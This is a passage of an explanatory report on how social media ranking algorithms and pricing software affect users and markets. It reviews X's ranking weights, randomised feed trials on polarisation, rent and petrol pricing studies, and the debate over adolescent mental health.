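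Changes of order like the one in the table may be rare. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking program, ran it on posts about the 2024 American election and found that the new weights barely altered the order; the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.995. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights to see whether any would reduce the advantage of posts that link to unreliable sources, but about three-quarters increased it. A different kind of rule, which removes much of a post's score unless the program also predicts enough replies and quotations, worked better. It reduced the share of views going to unreliable sources by about 8 per cent. These figures come from a simulation, since outsiders cannot run X's own models.

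X also adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and reader of an original post follow each other, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code. The dog post would score 0.98 if it came from a friend, far above a stranger's quarrel, but a friend's quarrel would score 1.63, more than it did in 2023. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed and that the boost for friends had reduced it by an order of magnitude, but Bier gave no data.

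X keeps changing the formula, which limits how long any audit of it stays current. Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reported in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies so that the ranking could ignore their predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this part was switched on.

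### Whether the ranking matches what users want

X's weights show what the company rewards, but auditors have to ask users whether they are happy with the result. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected data for an audit they published in a journal in 2025. A browser extension saved the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed while hiding the page. Participants then judged these posts, mixed in random order with ten from their chronological feed. For each post, one question was whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

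On that question, the ranking scored slightly higher than the chronological feed overall, by 0.06 SD, but lower on political posts, by 0.18 SD. The ranking raised anger more than any other emotion, by 0.75 SD in political posts. After reading a ranked political post, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own. However, they also felt somewhat happier after reading ranked posts. The participants were younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more of them were Democrats, so the averages could differ in the full population.

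Epstein and colleagues asked users about their values rather than about individual posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, when, as far as outsiders know, the platform still used the old reply weight. Each participant answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values expressed in posts. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in posts from accounts they followed. They also compared it with the values that made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks.

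The audit used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation between people's values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, so people seem to choose accounts that share their values. The correlation between people's values and those in the posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15. Overall, the algorithm promoted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring and dependability.

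The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X may therefore be roughly neutral for Republicans and misaligned mainly for Democrats.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the difference. Both groups tended to like and repost posts that matched their values. Their replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). If Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the formula multiplies each predicted reply by 13.5, the program will show them more such posts and get more replies, creating a feedback loop of the kind Lerman describes.

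The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people in a single day, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement. If that share applies to the same sample, Democrats, Republicans and everyone else together wrote only about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's summary of the study, overstates the finding by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Some of the replies fit that description, but likes and reposts were far more common and showed the opposite.

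The party difference could have other causes. Likes, reposts and replies across the whole platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that promoted whatever was popular could produce a similar gap without using a Democrat's own replies. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that there may simply be more right-wing content on X, or that party identities may provoke different reactions, and declined to choose between them. The study also took place just before a presidential election, when people may argue more than usual. An experiment that changed how the feed used replies for only some users could test directly whether that use causes the difference.

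Researchers disagree about what a reply indicates. Li and Gao count it as a thoughtful response because the user has to read the post and write something, and *The Inversion Problem* suggested commenting as a more deliberate signal than clicking. In Li and Gao's data, replies made up 46 per cent of all replies, reposts and quotations for posts linking to reliable sources, and 33 per cent for posts linking to unreliable ones. Giving replies more weight could therefore plausibly help reliable news while still filling a user's feed with people they want to argue with. The right weight depends on which of these effects the platform prioritises.

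### Problems with asking people what they want

Both audits treat what people say as a better guide to the intended goal than what they click. But people may give the answers they think they should, and may ask for a feed that never contradicts them.

Milli and colleagues found some support for the second worry. They took the roughly 20 posts each participant had judged and built a new feed from the ten the participant most wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and posts by political opponents became rarer. The new feed did not significantly improve participants' feelings about the other side.

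This is partly because there were so few posts to choose from. Half of them came from the engagement ranking, so few may have been polite posts from opponents. When Milli and colleagues changed only how the new feed broke ties, so that it favoured posts without hostility, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side and avoided the shift towards the reader's own side. A feed based on asking users can therefore be less one-sided, but the designer has to add a rule for it.

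Stated preferences seem to contain information that clicks miss. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked people's feeds by the values they had chosen and compared the order with the engagement ranking. The average correlation was 0.06, or almost none, although it ranged from −0.57 to 0.67 for individual users. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tested 38 Americans aged 18 to 24 and found that 34 of them engaged with different news from the news they wanted. They interviewed 20 of those 34 and asked them to build a news feed for an imagined person. The participants chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed for engagement. However, people may well choose more responsibly for someone imaginary than for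 themselves when they are tired.

Better evidence comes from asking people how they feel after they follow a recommendation. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to accept the first kind and enjoyed it more, but after the second kind they felt better off, thought their time was better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that measured only acceptance and immediate enjoyment would choose the recommender that leaves users worse off, and might lose revenue as a result.

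Even a perfect measure of what users want would leave the effect on society unknown. Milli and colleagues asked users about political opponents immediately after each post, so the extra dislike they found might have faded within hours. The comparison with a chronological feed could also understate the effect, because the ranking already shapes that feed by influencing which accounts people follow and what those accounts write to gain attention. When Twitter first released its code, Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that publishing a formula does not reveal the feedback between users and the algorithm, which takes experiments to understand.

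## Randomised trials of social media feeds

A randomised trial of a feed assigns each person a version by chance. When people choose for themselves, those who pick different feeds also differ in other ways. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that, in 2023, X users who had chosen the chronological feed were older than other users, more likely to have a college education (63 per cent against 56) and more likely to use X for hard news. If their political views also differed, comparing the two groups would not show whether the feed was the cause. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is probably the cause.

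Most of these trials measure *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of very large trials with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known of these, in which randomly chosen users got a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

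People in the chronological group spent much less time on both platforms and liked and commented less, according to the summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what people saw, and content from the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarisation, views on issues, knowledge of the election or turnout.

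The sister trials had similar results. Neither removing reshared posts nor cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third detectably changed polarisation. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* studied about 63,000 users and removed political adverts from some of their feeds for six weeks, again with no detectable effect on attitudes or turnout. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that the changes to feeds "did not reduce polarization".

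Wagner also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the project's independence, though he called the studies rigorous. According to Princeton University (2023), where Guess works, the academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could reject a proposed design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranked feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" measures altered the control group's feed in the middle of the trial, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

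The ranked feed in the trial had 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent fall and had applied throughout the trial, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them. The measures could account for almost half of the gap, but probably not all of it, especially since the trial began almost six weeks before election day. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall.

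It is harder to say what this means for the finding on attitudes. The trial may have compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, in which case the result might not hold for an ordinary month on Facebook. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect, as Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* notes. Nor can anyone settle the matter by running the trial again. Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020, Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

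### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from the feeds of people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both this change and its reverse on X, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, ranked or chronological, for an average of seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

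Among the 1,206 participants, those who switched to the ranked feed scored 0.12 SD more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views on current events than those who did not switch. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who did not. Those who switched also used X more.

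Switching the ranking off moved the index by only 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this group was three times as large, which made the estimate more precise. Neither change detectably affected party loyalty, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each version of some participants' feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3 per cent of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5 per cent in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11.3 per cent and 26.7 per cent respectively. Conservative posts were also somewhat more common in the ranked feed. Some people who were new to the ranked feed began to follow the activists it showed them. By the end, 11.7 per cent of those new to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account,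 against 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

When people follow an account they found through the ranked feed, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. Among people who had spent the trial on the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years probably already follows accounts it led them to, so many of those accounts' posts will still appear after they turn it off.

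The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the main effect, because the researchers could see which accounts people followed for only 556 people in the group that had started on the chronological feed. People who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one than other people do. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for personality.

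The result matters here because a change in ranking shifted people's opinions as a side effect, and few of them could have traced the shift to its cause. The shift was to the right, but a shift in either direction is not in itself a harm. The trial cannot separate the effect of optimising for engagement from the effect of the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, since either could affect what the feed promotes.

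### Moving hostile posts

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed one kind of content. They used a language model to check each political post in a participant's X feed for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

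The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants who used X in a web browser and saw some political content. After three days of normal use, the extension began to rearrange some feeds. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

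After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group also reported less anger and sadness, and the second group reported more. These mood differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so few are likely to have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

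The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that one group lost nearly all its hostile posts and the other gained about 11 a day. Extra posts from one's own side may have an especially strong effect. The similarity could also be chance, since the margins of error run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurements the day after the trial ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feeling lasted.

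### Testing other ways to rank

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition for feed algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three of the entries and two rankings of their own on 9,386 Americans. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the treated participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time and left the control group's feeds unchanged.

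The five rankings were:

- **Uprank bridging** moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank bridging, downrank toxic** did the same and moved insults and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones in which, for instance, a liberal took a typically conservative view.
- **Diverse approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
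- **Add news** inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Taken together, the rankings lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards opponents narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Part of this came from people feeling less warm towards their own side, so the figure is not quite comparable with the 2.1 degrees in the X trial, which measured only warmth towards opponents. Adding news (0.044 SD) and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down (0.042 SD) had the largest effects, but the trial was too small to show that they worked better than the other three.

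People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best available even for its own business. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and the decline was largest for the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Adding news also reduced polarisation the most, on the point estimates. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

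The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed. With ten outcomes and the usual 5 per cent standard, about one trial in three or four would produce at least one false positive even if the rankings had no effect, depending on how closely the outcomes are related. The fall in polarisation met that standard but not a stricter one. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all five rankings, which supports the finding.

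Other trials have produced different results on whether changing feeds reduces engagement. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* reports an experiment that hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on those platforms, saw fewer adverts and moved to platforms where the experiment hid nothing. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement, but their trial was shorter and could have missed a small loss.

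Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can test their own without having to work around a company's secret algorithm. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a trial in which William Brady's team wrote three feeds and assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by engagement contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents and underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. A third feed, which limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic content, reduced these distortions. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more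 than those on the engagement feed did.

In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Jason Burton and colleagues describe an experiment conducted outside any real platform. 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about political and social topics. Another 1,000 gave their views on the same topics, read feeds of three posts each and gave their views again. Of the five rankings tested, feeds built from posts approved by the reader's own political side produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, yet readers rated these feeds as more insightful. Just as clicks can differ from stated values, approval was a poor guide to whether a feed had served its reader. Because readers saw only three posts and were surveyed immediately, the experiment could measure only their first reactions.

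### Why the results differ

| Trial | Platform | Length of change | What changed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Ranking removed | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Ranking added or removed | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down or up | Opponents rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
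| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Down 0.027 SD |

Gauthier and colleagues favour persistence as the explanation. If the ranked feed affects people by changing whom they follow, removing it later will do little, and the Meta trial would have found no effect even if Facebook's algorithm had once had a large one. Persistence is also consistent with the trial of hostile posts, because Piccardi and colleagues moved those posts down even when they came from accounts the user followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves them in place. But no one has tested persistence on Facebook, which would require people who had never used its ranked feed. Persistence also cannot explain why polarisation did not change on X when the ranking was new to people.

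The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts in the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political. On Facebook in 2020, posts linking to political news made up 3.9 per cent of what American adults saw, according to Iyer. Iyer's measure is narrower because it leaves out political posts without a link, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rearranging a Facebook feed affects much less political content. The Ranking Challenge could have tested this, but it altered all three platforms at once for each participant, so its result for polarisation cannot be broken down by platform.

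Some attitudes may change too slowly to shift in weeks. This may explain why party loyalty didn't change, but it is a poor explanation for null results on affective polarisation. People's opinions about a war or a court case are easier to change than their feelings about a party they have disliked for decades, and in the X trial only the opinions changed. Guess and colleagues also suggested that three months might be too short. However, Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings about the other party in seven days, and six months of the Ranking Challenge did not produce an obviously larger effect.

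A simpler possibility is that the trials changed different things. Removing Facebook's ranking exposed people to less incivility and more untrustworthy content, and any effects on polarisation could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to the posts most likely to cause hostility. Some of the apparent conflict also comes from imprecise estimates. Gauthier and colleagues' figures for switching the ranking on imply a margin of error of about ±0.035 SD for partisanship and affective polarisation, so their trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the Ranking Challenge.

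Differences in content and persistence together seem to explain most of the pattern. If so, the Meta result is sound evidence that giving long-standing users a chronological feed did not make them less polarised in late 2020, but weak evidence about how years of ranking had already affected them.

### What the viewers' trials leave out

All of these trials change what some people see and leave the rest of the platform unchanged. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), the communication scholar David Clementson argues that they therefore miss a change in the supply of information. As in Lerman's feedback loop, people who post learn what ranking rewards, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Small effects on individual viewers could therefore coexist with serious damage to the whole system.

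In a hypothetical example, authors have learned that hostility spreads, so 30 of every 100 new posts are hostile. Readers see 30 hostile posts in 100 on a chronological feed and 40 on the ranked feed, so a trial comparing the two measures a difference of 10. If the platform then drops the ranking for everyone, and authors gradually return to writing 15 hostile posts in 100, readers will see 25 fewer than before. The trial would have missed 15 of those 25 because both groups were reading posts by authors who had adapted to the ranking.

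Let b be the effect on a person of changing their own feed, and c the effect on them of changing everyone else's. Changing the whole platform has an effect of b + c, if the two simply add, but a trial that changes just a few people's feeds measures only b. Clementson argues that c may be large, and Stray and colleagues accept that their design cannot measure it.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing people's feeds changes what they post. In the experiment that Stalinski reports, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer, so one user's feed can affect what others later read. Brady's engagement feed, however, did not significantly change what its users posted, liked or shared. This is weaker evidence against Clementson's claim than it looks, because most of those users' readers presumably kept their usual feeds, so an angry post would have received about as much attention as before.

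Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, tested the effect of rewards more directly, using 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns and abortion drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care, but even the candidates who gained most from divisive issues were no more likely to raise them. This counts against a simple version of the supply argument. However, candidates have to answer to voters, unlike anonymous accounts, and a candidate can keep tweeting about health care while becoming angrier about it.

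Ordinary users may respond more readily. Ceylan and Wood (2026) write in *From Likes to Trusts* that people quickly learn to share attention-grabbing material because it earns likes. They report that rewarding accuracy reduced the misinformation people shared without lowering engagement.

To test Clementson's argument on a real platform, researchers would have to randomise authors. The platform could pick some authors at random, rank their posts by a different formula for all of their readers, and compare what the two groups of authors write over the following year. This would show how rewards change what authors write. To find the effect on readers, researchers could divide the platform into communities whose members mostly read one another, and change the ranking for everyone in some, half the members in others and no one in the rest. Comparing people who kept the old ranking in half-changed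 communities with people in unchanged communities would show how other members' feeds affect them.

Both designs are difficult. Communities overlap, and a trial needs many of them to distinguish a real effect from local events such as an election scandal. Authors might also take months to notice that different posts now get attention. Only the company could run such a trial on Facebook or X. Bluesky is more open. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta released MySky, a feed that Bluesky users can inspect and adjust (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*). But authors would have little reason to change how they write unless a large share of their readers used the new feed.

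### Whether a very small effect matters

A fall of 0.027 SD would move a person of average polarisation from the 50th percentile to about the 49th, a change too small for their friends to notice.

Even a small effect could matter because platforms reach so many people. If polarisation follows a bell curve and everyone on a platform with 100 million users becomes less polarised by 0.027 SD, the number who are more than two standard deviations above the old average falls from about 2.28 million to 2.13 million, or roughly 140,000 fewer very hostile people. However, the trial did not show that the most hostile users shifted as much as everyone else. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares its 1.5-degree effect with a long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect equals about two and a half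 years of that rise. One-off exercises such as a quiz or a conversation with an opponent have a larger effect, 5.4 degrees on average, but it wears off, whereas a platform can leave a new ranking in place.

The team also expects a full rollout to have a larger effect than the trial, because the trial's extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and because people who write posts had no reason to adapt. Both expectations are reasonable but untested, and the second depends on how ranking changes what people post, which no trial has yet measured.

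Sceptics reply that multiplying a tiny effect by a huge population can make almost anything sound important. The University of Pennsylvania's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* gives the example of Russian trolls, whose posts reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election but made up only about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large groups of Americans over time and found no significant link between use of four platforms and a decline in the ability to tell true claims from false ones. That study was not a trial and did not isolate the effect of ranking, but it gives no sign of a large effect hidden in the averages.

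Which argument is better depends on the kind of harm. Lost minutes add up fairly simply, because somebody could have spent each one on something else. It is much less clear that 1.5 degrees of warmth adds up to anything if it never changes how a person votes or treats a neighbour, and support for political violence did not change in the Ranking Challenge. Anyone who counts the small benefit across a whole population must also count the small cost. The same rankings made people's experience worse by 0.038 SD, which would also reach all 100 million users.

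## Natural experiments in markets and whole populations

The feed trials changed the feeds of only a few people. Companies and governments sometimes make much larger changes, such as launching a product in some towns before others or passing a law that applies from a fixed date. A *natural experiment* uses one of these unrandomised changes to estimate cause and effect. If the change reaches everyone in a place at once, the study can also capture people's effects on one another.

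Suppose a new service reaches College A in 2010 and College B in 2011. Between 2009 and 2010, the share of students reporting depression rises from 20 to 24 per cent at A and from 25 to 27 per cent at B. The rise at B indicates how much the share at A would have risen without the service, so the estimated effect of the service is 4 − 2 = 2 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

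The two colleges don't have to be alike, and in this example B had more depression from the start. But the method assumes that depression would have risen by the same amount at both without the service (the *parallel trends* assumption). If A also cut its counselling budget in 2010, the estimate is wrong. Researchers can check whether depression changed by similar amounts at both colleges in earlier years, but not whether it would have continued to. A staggered rollout across hundreds of colleges makes the assumption safer, because another cause would have to reach each college at the same time as the service to distort the estimate.

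### Petrol prices in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, tested whether pricing software raises prices in a real market, as it did in simulations. They studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to the authorities, but there is no public list of those that bought the software. The researchers therefore inferred adoption from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to a rival. Most of these shifts came at about the time the software spread.

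A station might buy the software because local competition was already changing, in which case a simple comparison with other stations would mislead. Assad and colleagues addressed this by using brand headquarters' adoption decisions, since a station whose brand was adopting the software everywhere was likely to get it regardless of local conditions. This approach fails if headquarters that bought the software also made other changes that raised margins.

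In a 2020 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with a competitor. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did. For a station that earns 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase would add about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 for a 50-litre tank.

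The difference between markets is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations forecast demand, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs gradually learning not to undercut each other. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers could not inspect the programs.

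### Rent-setting software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and has used competing landlords' private data to do so. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) matched the dates on which property managers adopted such software with rents and occupancy in individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Managers who used it charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. A landlord with better information might do the same without collusion.

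Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination among landlords by comparing models of how rents are set. A model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit fitted the data better than the alternative. Under that model, coordination adds an average of $25 a month to the rent of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.26 billion a year in total.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). A summary by the housing coalition NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, puts the estimate at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that uses the software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

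The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) explains where the estimate starts. If one building raises its rent by 1 per cent, demand for its apartments falls by 4.79 per cent, because tenants can go elsewhere. If every building does so, demand falls by only 1.93 per cent. The economists assumed that software users face something between the two, depending on the share of apartments that use the software. With a share of one quarter, the figure is

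4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93) = 4.08

In the textbook model, a seller facing demand elasticity e charges its cost multiplied by e/(e − 1). A fall in elasticity from 4.79 to 4.08 therefore raises the rent by just under 5 per cent, or about $73 on an apartment that would otherwise rent for $1,500.

This method assumes that landlords who use the software coordinate, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether they do. It also assumes that tenants' sensitivity to rent stays the same as rents rise, and it leaves out any gains from better information. The $25 estimate therefore seems more reliable, although it still depends on a model of how landlords behave.

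Economists disagree about what even that estimate represents. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling data can change rents even when each landlord acts alone. An article from PYMNTS suggests that coordination might add so little because apartment buildings are usually nearly full, so a tenant who faces a higher rent already has few vacancies to move to.

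RealPage denies fixing rents. It says its software recommends decreases as well as increases, and that landlords can reject the recommendations and often do. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models on competitors' private data only when that data is at least a year old, and to accept a monitor. In a separate case brought by tenants, landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million.

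San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have banned rent-pricing algorithms, according to the University of Florida's *Data debate*. New York passed a statewide ban in October 2025, and RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violates its freedom of speech. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms in every industry, but forbids only using a shared algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices.

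### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004, spread to other colleges in stages and admitted the general public in 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates of its arrival at each college with a long-running survey of students' health. Using difference-in-differences, the paper found that Facebook worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. More students also reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work. The paper's evidence points to unfavourable comparisons with other students as the cause.

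Elite colleges got Facebook first, so the result rests on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health at those colleges would have followed the same trend as elsewhere. But the study measured what happened when a whole campus gained access, which the feed trials could not do.

The study cannot show what a feed algorithm does. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook did not yet have a feed; students visited one another's profiles instead. Most other evidence on social media and mental health is similarly limited, because it compares people who use a platform with people who do not. The estimated effect therefore includes bullying, lost sleep and contact with friends as well as anything that ranking for engagement adds. A study of ranking would need a different event, such as a platform introducing a ranked feed in some countries a year before others.

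### The dispute over adolescent distress

Suicide, self-harm and reported depression have risen among American teenagers since about 2012. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt attribute much of the rise to smartphones and social media. Their critics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, think the evidence supports a much smaller role.

The critics' best argument is that the measured effects are small. Trials that ask people to give up social media for a few weeks mostly find modest improvements, although Haidt disputes that description. In surveys, the link between use and distress is weak. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) studied young Australians just before the country's ban on accounts for under-16s. The psychologist José César Perales, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Most young Australians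 intended to continue using social media*, described the links it found between having an account and anxiety or depression as very weak or negligible. Starting younger was also only weakly associated with worse scores. Other causes, such as economic hardship, are plausible, and teenage suicide began rising around 2008, which is rather early for social media to be the main explanation.

*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) gives the strongest reply. Twenge and Haidt's claim is about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined social media and used it for years, whereas in a typical trial researchers ask a few existing users, usually adults, to stop for one to three weeks. A girl who quits alone may still see posts on her friends' phones, pick up their anxiety and miss the plans they make online. In the notation used earlier for feeds, the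 trial measures b, the effect of changing one person's use, but the claim is about b + c, which also includes the effect of everyone else's use.

Felton's argument weakens the case against Twenge and Haidt but doesn't show that c is large. A trial can test whether it is by asking whole groups to quit. Felton cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that gave suggestive evidence of larger effects per person, though only about a third of the surrounding group members complied. Braghieri and colleagues studied a change that reached whole communities and found a fairly small effect, but on older students using a much simpler product.

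Social media probably worsens some teenagers' mental health, though nobody has established how much of the national trend it explains. American juries found Meta liable in 2026 for harming young users, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Australia's Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (2026) still describes the evidence of harm to most adolescents as inconclusive.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

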